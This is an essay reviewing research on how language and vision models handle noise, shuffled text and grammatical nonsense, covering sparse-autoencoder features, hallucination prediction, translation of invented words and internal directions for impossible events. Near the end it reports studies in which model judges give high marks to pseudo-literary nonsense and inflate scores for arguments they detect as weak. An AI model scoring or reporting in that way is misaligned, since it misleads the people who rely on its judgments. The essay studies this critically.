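Even if every prompt produces its own activations, researchers still have to work out from them how the model interpreted the prompt. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for inputs with little or no structure, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break the activations into features. They argue that as an input becomes less structured, a model activates more concepts that have little to do with it. They link this to hallucinations, here meaning statements in a reply that its source does not support.

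Suresh and colleagues base their argument on three experiments, each on a different model. They gave pure noise only to an image model. They gave shuffled text to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and had Gemma 2B-IT, a chat model with about two billion weights, summarise 1,006 ordinary articles. They acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently.

### Features from noise images

The vision model, CLIP ViT-B/32, learned to match images with captions by training on 1.4 billion image-caption pairs. It cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Suresh and colleagues generated 1.3 million images by drawing every colour value at random from a bell curve. They ran these images through the model and trained a separate SAE on each layer's activations from these images alone. Each SAE had 49,152 features to represent activation vectors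 of 768 numbers.

Suresh and colleagues then tested whether the features meant anything by running the vision model on 50,000 ordinary photographs. For each feature in a random sample, they picked the 16 photographs that activated it most and measured its "semantic purity", or how similar the labels of those photographs were. CLIP turns each label into a vector, and the purity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). They counted a feature as interpretable if its purity was at least 0.75.

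Suresh and colleagues used a stricter test, "steerability". They took photographs that did not activate a feature, added a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, and checked whether the model's top label changed to the feature's label. A feature passed only if the top label changed to the feature's label for all 32 photographs in a random batch.

Many features passed the purity test, and a smaller number were steerable, mainly in the early and middle layers. Features in the early layers tended to respond to textures or positions, such as the last patch in each row. In layer 6, one feature responded to furry dogs and another to cheeseburgers, and a feature in layer 11 responded to sharks. Most of the features depended on the random start of training. When Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs from different random starts, the two sets shared 35% of their features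 in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers.

The experiment by Suresh and colleagues supports the claim that noise changes the activations along some directions that also respond to dogs or sharks in photographs. They draw the stronger conclusion that the model ascribes coherent concepts to noise. But the labels for these directions come entirely from the photographs, and none of the tests shows that the model treats a particular noise image as a picture of a dog.

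Some of the matches could also be due to chance. If an SAE has 64 times as many directions as the vectors have entries, some of those directions will probably point roughly towards "dog". Suresh and colleagues do not report how many random directions would pass the same tests.

### What steering can establish

A direction can respond to dog photographs without affecting the model's answer. The steering test rules this out for the features that pass, because adding them changes the label in the expected way. The test does not show that the SAE found a concept the model was using when it processed noise.

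If a random direction happens to point slightly towards the model's direction for dogs, dog photographs will tend to activate it, and adding enough of it to any image will push the label towards "dog". The direction could therefore pass both tests even though it was not learned from noise. Suresh and colleagues chose the strength of each direction by trying a range of values, so some features may work only at strengths that noise never produces.

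Work on language models shows that this concern is realistic. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting value. These restricted SAEs scored almost as high as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about which language Parisians speak as French.

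Training does contribute something, since the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely at random. Their test also changes many features together, so the result may not apply directly to the photographs. But the result shows that successful steering is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own concepts, unless random directions do clearly worse.

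### Features in untrained models

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) lists the related problem that SAEs trained on random or unfamiliar data often capture quirks of the data instead of patterns inside the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs find seemingly interpretable features in models that have learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the activations that ordinary text produced.

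To score a feature, a language model described it from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in other texts. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained model, but in the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

These scores did not reflect a difference between the features. Most features in the randomised models responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular tokens. A feature for "hen" can appear without any learning, because even a random network receives the same embedding each time "hen" occurs. Heap and colleagues claim that a high interpretability score does not prove that an SAE has learned something from a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from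 trained models.

Repeated words cannot explain the features from noise images, which contain no repeated words or shapes. But the photographs used to interpret those features have structure, and even an untrained vision model might respond similarly to photographs that share textures. Testing a vision model with random weights would show how much of the semantic purity comes from the photographs. This objection applies less to the steerable features, because an untrained model has no learned connection between its activations and the labels.

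Heap and colleagues also gave the trained Pythia models random vectors in place of embeddings, with a new vector each time a token appeared. The interpretability scores fell to about chance. The language model that wrote the descriptions saw the text, while Pythia received noise unrelated to it, so no description of the text could have predicted Pythia's activations. The low scores therefore do not show that the noise result fails to reproduce in language models. A comparable test would train an SAE on a language model's response to noise and then look for features that respond to real text.

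### More active features in shuffled text

Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from natural text or images, then counted the number of active features (L0) on shuffled inputs. They shuffled each text by cutting it into chunks of a fixed number of words and putting the chunks in random order. The table shows the average L0 at five of Pythia-160m's 12 layers.

| Layer | Normal text | 30-word chunks | 6-word chunks | Single words |
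| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

The largest increase was at layer 9, where shuffling single words added about 81 active features. Suresh and colleagues describe this as an effect of the middle layers, but layer 9 is three quarters of the way through the model, and the largest proportional increase was at layer 11, where L0 rose by a factor of 2.7.

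The effect on images was much smaller. When Suresh and colleagues shuffled patches of 28 by 28 pixels, L0 at layer 6 of the vision model rose from 966 to 1,004, or about 4%. No other layer gained more than 8 features. These counts are hard to interpret as numbers of concepts. The vectors have 768 entries, so 768 suitable directions are enough to build any of them, and a description that uses 966 SAE features is not sparse.

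### Whether more features mean more concepts

The large increase in Pythia-160m has at least three possible explanations. Suresh and colleagues think the model imposes structure that the input does not have. Another is that the model reasonably keeps several meanings open. In "river bank", the word "river" settles the meaning of "bank". In a shuffled text, "bank" could refer to a river or to money, so a model that activates features for both is representing real uncertainty.

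It is also possible that the SAE needs more features to describe an unfamiliar vector, whatever that vector means to the model. Suppose an SAE has learned two features with directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), because every activation in normal text points along one or the other. Each of those activations needs one feature. If shuffled text produces the activation (2, 1), the SAE can rebuild it only by using both:

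1.25a + 1.25b = (1.25, 0) + (0.75, 1) = (2, 1)

The number of active SAE features (L0) has doubled, but the model may not be using either concept here. It may be representing something for which the SAE has no feature.

L0 can be misleading even on familiar data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. When an SAE could use fewer features at once than the data contained, it mixed them together but still rebuilt the activations better than an SAE with the correct features. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common.

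Researchers can check how badly an SAE fits new activations by measuring the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average squared error of the rebuilt vectors / variance of the original vectors

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 means the SAE does worse than guessing the average vector every time. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) examines SAEs on CLIP models and proposes not steering an image when the FVU is too high. Suresh and colleagues report an FVU of about 0.19 for layer 9 of Pythia-160m on normal text, but no value for shuffled text. A high value for shuffled text would support the explanation that the SAE fits the activations badly, but a low value would not settle the question, since an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong features.

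*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, gives more weight to this explanation. They expect an unfamiliar input to produce many active features, a large reconstruction error, or both. They treat the SAE as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which can work even if its individual features have no clear meaning. They still call the extra features "spurious concepts".

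The later paper also has a cleaner experiment. The team trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories that should contain no typing mistakes, and gave every character its own token. Typing mistakes were therefore new to the model, and adding one could not change how the tokeniser split a word. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a mistake than when none did.

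The team then added typing mistakes to a standard set of multiple-choice questions. With mistakes in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model. The number of active features in Llama also rose as the mistakes increased. This does not show that the extra features caused the wrong answers, since damaged questions are harder to answer anyway. Oddly, GPT-4o mini lost 7 points with mistakes in 5% of the words but only 6 more when the share rose to 75%, so something besides the mistakes may have contributed to the initial drop.

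### Predicting unfaithful summaries

The experiment with Gemma 2B-IT comes closest to predicting a language model's output from its activations. Suresh and colleagues asked the model to summarise each of the 1,006 articles at temperature 0. A separate program, HHEM-2.1, compared each summary with its article and gave the summary a hallucination score from 0 (faithful) to 1 (unfaithful). This score measures whether the article supports the summary, not whether the summary is true.

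The researchers then recorded the strongest response of each of 16,384 SAE features to any token in the article. They predicted the hallucination score from these values using partial least squares, which reduces them to a few weighted sums (here, four) chosen for their relation to the score. To test the predictions, they divided the articles into ten groups and predicted the scores in each group with a formula fitted to the other nine.

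The best predictions came from layer 11, with an R² of 0.271. R² measures how much better the predictions are than always guessing the average score:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

The squared errors were therefore 27% smaller than those from guessing the average, so the typical error was about 15% smaller. Predictions of whether a summary's score would be above or below the median were right 73.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18, the latest layer tested, predicted the scores no better than chance.

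This is prediction, because the formula uses activations from the article before the model writes the summary. But it may rely on something simpler than confused concepts. A long article gives every feature more chances to reach a high value, and long articles and some subjects may also be harder to summarise. Suresh and colleagues don't report how well an article's length or subject would predict the score, though an operator could measure both without access to the model.

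The method was less consistent on other tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, features from layer 11 ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 70.8% of the time, versus 68.9% for an existing method that compares the model's replies with each other. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the figures were 53.9% and 66.4%.

The summaries also don't test the proposed link between unstructured inputs and hallucination. The articles were ordinary text, and the formula used which features were active and how strongly, but did not measure whether a higher L0 led to worse summaries. The vision model provides a more direct test. L0 at layer 6 weakly predicted whether the model would mislabel an image, ranking a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 64.8% of the time for natural images and 61.3% for shuffled ones. Shuffling the images did not make the relationship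 stronger.

### Suppressing ten features

To test whether features in Gemma 2B-IT affected its summaries, Suresh and colleagues selected the ten that contributed most to the predictions at layer 11. They set their strengths to zero while the model ran and left the rest of each activation vector unchanged. They report that the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 for the 252 articles with the highest original scores, about a quarter of the total.

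The intervention changed the summaries, but part of the improvement could come from how the researchers selected the articles. If they choose the worst summaries and then disturb the model in any way, the new summaries will tend to be closer to average. Suppressing ten random features would show how large this effect is, but Suresh and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not report what suppression did to the other three quarters of the summaries, and they do not test the ten features on new articles.

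The published examples also show that a lower score can reflect different kinds of improvement. In one, the original summary included an invented completion date for a review of care homes in Wales, and the new one left it out. In another, the problem was a failure to summarise the article more than an invented fact. The original said only that a boy's story was a reminder to stay positive, while the new summary described his illness and his following on social media.

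### Plateaus and sudden changes

Steering and shuffling both move activations away from those of a familiar input. A small move does not always have a small effect, and researchers can see this by gradually changing one input's activations into another's. They take two texts that differ only in the last token, record the activations at that token near the start of the model, and blend one set into the other in small steps. At each step they put the blend into the model and record the output x. If A and B are the outputs for the two original texts, the relative distance is

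d = distance from x to A / (distance from x to A + distance from x to B)

The value of d is 0 when the output matches the first text and 1 when it matches the second. For some pairs of texts, d rises steadily, but for others it stays near 0 for much of the way, jumps almost to 1 within a few steps, and then hardly changes. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus.

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus become flatter and the jump between them sharper as the activations pass through more layers. The MLPs are the main cause, because the plateaus disappear when researchers hold the MLP outputs constant during the blend, while holding the attention layers' outputs constant changes the curves little.

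Many mild bends can add up to a sudden jump. Suppose, for example, that each layer turns a position p between 0 and 1 into 3p² − 2p³, which moves p slightly towards the nearer end.

| Starting position | After one layer | After five layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Someone who had tested only positions up to 0.3 would see no change after five layers and have no reason to expect the jump at 0.5. Extrapolating from familiar inputs works while the new input stays on the same plateau, but measurements on the plateau do not show where it ends. Similarly, in steering, half of a push that changes a photograph's label may do nothing.

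These experiments show that distance from a familiar input poorly predicts how much the output will change. They don't show whether shuffled text or noise tends to land near a jump, because GPT-2 Large is an old model and the blends are activations that real text may never produce.

### Random text in language models

None of this work gave a language model random tokens and recorded its replies. Several papers from 2026 come closer, although they measure different things. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, asked whether a model's next-token probabilities become more even when the prompt is meaningless. The measure, called entropic deviation, is

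ED = 1 − H / log V

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and V is the size of the vocabulary. ED is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if one token is certain. In three large open models, the average was 0.338 after meaningful prompts and 0.297 after prompts such as random characters, nonsense syllables or nothing at all. Hryszko concludes that about 88% of the concentration comes from the model's weights and not from the prompt.

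However, the averages cover about 500 generated tokens, so after the first few words the model is mostly continuing its own text. The values also look wrong. For Llama-3.3-70B, an ED of 0.338 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 2,400 tokens, even when it continued Wikipedia articles. The reported standard deviation within a text, 0.44, is close to the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1 with that average, so most individual values would have to be near 0 or 1. This suggests a fault in how the software recorded the probabilities.

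In *SyntaxBench* (2026), models usually found random strings easier than English ones on tasks such as counting characters. The tokenisers packed about 3.2 characters into each token of English but only 1.9 into each token of a random string, so more of the English letters were hidden inside longer tokens. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that the effect on a model's activations depends on the kind of meaningless text added to the prompt. Repeated meaningless tokens cause a small, uniform change, whereas a random sentence shifts the activations in more varied ways and can make the answers worse.

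Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, provide the best evidence about replies. They estimated how often a model would respond to 40 randomly chosen tokens with at least 20,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. They chose each prompt token by drawing a random point from a region with the same centre and spread as a model's token embeddings, then taking the token nearest to that point.

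Very long replies can be too rare to find by simple sampling. The program therefore starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies, which sets a cut-off length. It makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting only new ones whose replies still reach the cut-off, until it has 1,000 again. It then repeats the process with a higher cut-off. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, it did this three times and estimated that about 1 in 3,000 random prompts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) would produce a very long reply. A tester using 200 ordinary random prompts would have had about a 94% chance of seeing no reply that long.

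The table shows some of the estimates for two sets of prompts. One set uses the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and gives every model the same kind of text. The other uses the tested model's own embeddings.

| Model | Long replies, Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Long replies, prompts from own embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% |
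| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | not tested |

Eshra and colleagues compared the estimates with direct sampling in four cases and found that they agreed, but none of those cases involved anything as rare as the long replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. Some open models wrote that they were confused or repeating themselves and then carried on.

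The way the tokens were chosen mattered as much as the model. Nemotron-Nano-9B almost never ran on after prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B, but did so more than half the time after prompts based on its own embeddings. The rates differed by a factor of almost 60, so testing the model on one kind of random prompt would not have predicted how it responded to the other. Glitch tokens may be part of the reason. In some models they lie near the average embedding, where a search for the nearest token could find them, and a different model's tokeniser would often split the same strings into familiar pieces. Eshra and colleagues do not test this explanation.

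## Grammatical sentences that mean nothing

A sentence can be grammatical and still mean nothing, unlike a string of random tokens, which has no grammar either. Some such sentences use invented words, like "The gostak distims the doshes", which Andrew Ingraham discussed in a 1903 book of lectures. Others use ordinary words whose meanings do not combine, like "The hen's Tuesday persuaded every prime number." A model that replies as if such a sentence made sense may or may not have detected the problem.

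### Translating invented words

A reader can infer from Ingraham's sentence that doshes can be counted and distimmed, and that a gostak can distim them. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested how much more a language model can infer. They replaced most or all of the content words in English texts with invented strings and asked models to translate the result into normal English. They kept words such as "the", "to" and "her", and endings such as "-ed".

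One text was an unpublished story containing the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". From this sentence alone, a reader can tell only that a male person did something to an object. But elsewhere in the passage, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". People often pull up a chair and sit down, so "zawk" could mean "chair". The man's zawk also ends up "plonge to hers", which would fit a chair placed next to hers. The model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair"; the original was "He dragged a second chair".

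This reconstruction shows that the clues were in the text, but not that the model used them in this way. In a larger follow-up study, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (2026), Lupyan and Yang write that they have "only the vaguest outlines of the mechanism involved".

Another text was a Reddit post asking whether ontbijtspek, a Dutch bacon, is eaten raw in the Netherlands. According to Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a newsletter article about the paper, the post appeared on the day of the experiment, so the model could not have seen it in training. The model turned it into a question about whether MSG, a flavour enhancer, is safe to eat in the United States. With a hint, it produced a question about Dutch smoked beef. In both versions, a couple buy some food, taste it at home, read the label afterwards and find contradictory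 advice online. The model recovered the kind of message from the remaining words and made up a subject. Someone who saw only the translation could not tell which parts the model had recovered and which it had invented.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had a model play *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written largely in invented words. Here the model could test its guesses, because the game responded to each command. When the model typed "Inspect glauds", the game replied "That's not a dape I recognise", and the model later correctly defined "dape" as a valid command. Many of its other definitions were vague, such as "an action related to interaction with gitches". It also misread "tunks" as a form of "tunik", tried the command "Tunik gitch", and concluded from the error message that tunking did not work.

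### How much meaning comes back

Lupyan and Yang measured the ability on 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort. They used a separate OpenAI model to turn each translation and its original into vectors, then measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical texts. The average similarity was 0.59, and passages ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. As a baseline, they compared each translation with a random original from the same genre, and the average similarity was 0.43.

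The gap of 0.16 shows that the translations were specific to their passages, but it doesn't measure how much of the meaning they recovered. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that in the middle of the scale, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details. The average falls in this range. In one of their examples, the original passage describes an old mare grazing in a sunny pasture. When the model had more of the surrounding text, its translation's score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, but the translation still described a young person playing and running about.

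Some of the best translations probably relied on memory. The translation of a passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99 and included the surname "Pirrip" where the input had "Strizz". The model could not have inferred "Pirrip" from grammar alone. To test whether the model needed to have seen a text before, Lupyan and Yang used nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The passages from training sources averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. This difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real effect, and 0.08 is half the gap between the translations and the baseline in the main test.

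An unpublished essay can also describe something covered in the model's training data. In the paper's leading example, an essay introduces a film character called Chow Mo-wan. His name in the input was "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", which the model translated as "a man, Chow". The hyphen may have suggested a Chinese name, but the model could hardly have produced "Chow" unless it had recognised the plot of *In the Mood for Love*, a film its training data almost certainly covered.

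The most surprising result came when Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word with "BLANK", which hides even which words are repeated. One passage began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro correctly reconstructed this as a passage about US federal law taking precedence over state law, with Massachusetts as the example state. But it made the dispute about warnings on cigarette packets, while the original was about labels on hearing aids. Across the 150 passages, GPT-5.1 did as well on average with blanks as with invented words, although its scores varied more. Perhaps the invented words gave misleading hints that offset the benefit of seeing repetitions, but Lupyan and Yang did not test this.

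Removing auxiliary verbs and prepositions made the translations worse, as did removing punctuation or capital letters. Passages with a higher proportion of grammar words were easier to translate. Passage difficulty was also fairly consistent between models, with a correlation of about 0.7 among those that reason before answering. A tester could therefore roughly predict which passages a new reasoning model would recover. The prediction would not extend to every type of model, because base models could not do the task and chat models without reasoning did it badly.

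People can recover some meaning from such texts too. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a children's story of about 600 words with invented content words. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". Nobody who had not read the story chose it.

### Text with no hidden original

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that these results are hard to reconcile with describing language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. They consider pattern matching a key ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. Cybernetic Forests replies that the structure in the prompt came from a person who knew what they meant, and that a statistical process can fill in such a structure without thinking.

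Where the structure came from matters more for predicting what a model will do with nonsense than whether the process counts as thinking. Every passage in these experiments began as a meaningful text, so the model could make a good guess. Lupyan and Yang also told the model to be specific and not to give up by writing "something" or "someone". A model that followed this instruction would translate any passage fluently, including one that had never meant anything.

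A better test would use passages that have no original text to recover. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) could supply them, because it has models write 20-sentence stories in a version of English with invented nouns, verbs or other words. If a tester asked a second model to translate such a story, the most accurate response would be that several readings are possible. A confident translation about a couple and their shopping would show that the model either had not distinguished a passage with an obscured meaning from one with no definite meaning, or had not mentioned the difference.

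### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for signs that they distinguish ordinary events from nonsensical ones. Brown University's announcement of the study, *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?*, illustrates the four categories they used with ways of cooling a drink.

| Category | Example | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
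| Probable | with ice | Possible and common |
| Improbable | with snow | Possible but uncommon |
| Impossible | with fire | Breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | with yesterday | Cannot be judged possible or impossible in any world |

In an inconceivable sentence, a word names the wrong type of thing for its role, such as "yesterday" where the sentence needs something physical. "Fire" at least names a physical thing that someone could hold near a drink.

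Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed in category and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs:

v = average of (activation for the more ordinary sentence − activation for the stranger one)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the "ice" sentence gives (3, 1) and the "yesterday" sentence gives (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). If the difference for another pair is (2, −2), then v is the average of the two differences, (2, −1.5). To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each activation by v and compared the results. If "The hen hatched an egg" gives (2, 1), its score is 2 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 2.5. If "The hen hatched a Tuesday" gives (1, 1), its score is 0.5. The first score is higher, so the method correctly picks the first sentence as the more ordinary one.

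The study covered 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with 13 billion weights. According to Brown University, the directions in the larger models could separate even improbable events from impossible ones with roughly 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers derived the "inconceivable" directions from sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", in which an abstract thing stands in for a physical one. The same directions also worked on new kinds of sentences, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", where an object does something only a person can do.

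Using the internal directions was often more reliable than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. Models tend to assign a higher probability to "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" than to the same sentence ending in "traveler", because microscopes have more to do with science. Comparing probabilities therefore gave the wrong answer for such pairs, which the internal directions usually got right. With less misleading sentences, probability can be enough. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which introduced the main set of sentences, found that the four categories could be told apart by the probabilities a model assigned to the sentences. Someone without access to the model's weights could use this method if the service reported token probabilities.

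### Size and the order of learning

In models with fewer than around two billion weights, the directions worked less well on new kinds of sentences, and probability did better for some comparisons. All four GPT-2 models are smaller than that, so the main findings come from only five models, from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. These five are small by the standards of 2026 and appear to be base models. Larger models probably make the same distinctions, since the ability improved with size, but the study did not include a current chat assistant.

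Lepori and colleagues found that models first learned to separate inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The same order appeared as models grew in size, as a single model was trained, and from earlier to later layers. Young children also find it hard to separate the improbable from the impossible. If this pattern holds in general, a large model that doesn't object to "cooled with yesterday" probably still has some internal sign of the problem, because inconceivable sentences are the easiest to distinguish.

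The directions also predicted how people would classify sentences. Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence along three of the directions and fitted a simple formula to predict from those scores what share of people would choose each category. They tested the formula on sentences left out of the fitting. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, from a task in which people judged whether an event was possible.

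| Someone is about to … | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from probability | People who answered "possible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

In these selected examples, the predictions from the directions closely follow people's answers and become less certain where people disagree. The directions also predict better than probability does across the full sets of sentences. They predict people's answers from a model's activations, which does not show what the model would write if someone asked it for advice on cleaning a cloud.

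The researchers tested whether the directions affect what models write by adding them to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards the impossible gave "new song" and "video game", and steering towards the inconceivable gave "smile" and "good thing". Steering did not always work. When Llama was steered towards the inconceivable, its ways to hit a ball still included a bat and a club.

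On average, the steered text became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But the lengths of the steering vectors could be a simpler explanation. An average difference between very unlike sentences may be a longer vector than one between similar sentences, and adding a longer vector disturbs the model more. Lepori and colleagues, who call the evidence preliminary, compared the steered text only with unsteered text. Adding a comparison with random vectors of matching lengths would help test this explanation.

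### High marks for pseudo-literary nonsense

A model that can distinguish sense from nonsense internally may still judge nonsense favourably. In March 2026, AFP reported in the Malay Mail on experiments by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. The starting text was plain: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then made the wording increasingly far-fetched, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He repeated the tests many times.

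One of the most extreme versions, which the models rated highly, began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and described photons whispering prayers. Heilig found that the models consistently preferred nonsense, with reasoning on or off, in versions from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The work had not been peer-reviewed, and the AFP report gives no average scores or number of trials, so the size of the effect is unclear.

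High marks for literary quality also don't clearly show that the models failed. "Photons whispering prayers" is inconceivable if taken literally, but so are many metaphors that readers admire. A judge could recognise that a text has no literal meaning and still like how it sounds or how it resembles experimental poetry. The ratings would be more worrying if the models praised the text for a coherent story, or if they gave equally high marks to any random selection of grand words.

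Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' assessment of it. This is harder to excuse than his other result, because a meaningless sentence gives no reason to accept or reject a conclusion. A sound judge would either ignore it or mark the argument down for clarity. Because the effect went in both directions, it is also hard to predict from outside how a given phrase will change the verdict.

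After Heilig published an earlier version of the experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. Later training data may instead have included his article or discussions of it. Either way, a model could pass the published test without getting better at judging new nonsense, so each retest needs phrases that nobody has posted online.

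### Whether people are any different

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told AFP that a model's rational judgement can be "short circuited" in this way, but he was not convinced that people are very different, because he expected almost any form of intelligence to have biases and blind spots.

This is plausible, since people also praise obscure writing that they do not understand. Testing it would require giving the same texts to people and models. Haverals and Martin (2025) made this kind of comparison for a different bias in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They had 556 people and 13 models evaluate passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4. Both groups favoured writing attributed to a human. So people and models can share a bias about literature, but this doesn't show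 that they share a weakness for nonsense.

Even if they do, the practical effects could differ. Shevlin said that if academic journals used language models to review submissions with little human oversight, for example, the process would be "ripe for exploitation". Human reviewers have different tastes, so a phrase that impresses one may annoy another. If a journal sends every submission to the same model, an author who finds a phrase that works can use it every time. Heilig also warned that when companies use models to judge the output of other models during development, such a preference could pass from one version to the next.

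Other work confirms that a model judge's verdict can depend on something other than the text it is supposed to assess. *The Silent Judge* had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two answers or two pieces of creative writing, with 100 pairs of each. Both models favoured texts labelled as dating from 2025 over those labelled 1950, and they favoured texts attributed to an expert. These labels are irrelevant but still meaningful, so the experiment does not cover pure nonsense.

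### Noticing a fault and answering anyway

The three lines of research cannot be joined into a single argument because they used different models. Lepori's group found internal signs of nonsense in small open models, while Lupyan's and Heilig's experiments used large commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot examine. The commercial models' responses do not show whether they detected the nonsense either, because a model asked for a translation or a mark out of 10 could detect a problem and still comply.

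Some evidence suggests that a model acting as a judge can detect a fault without lowering its score. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that models scored a bare assertion higher than a well-made counter-argument if the assertion matched beliefs from their training, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. The project's website (2026) adds that models detected weak arguments but inflated the scores anyway, and gives a figure of 88% for this. However, a weak argument still means something, and a model may have other reasons to favour a conclusion it was trained to accept.

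The same separation could occur with nonsense. Lepori's group found its directions at the full stop of a sentence. A chat model starts its reply several tokens later, after the template markers, and may not use the earlier information there. Training to be helpful may also favour answering over objecting. To find out, researchers would need to study both the activations and the replies of the same chat model, one with published weights.

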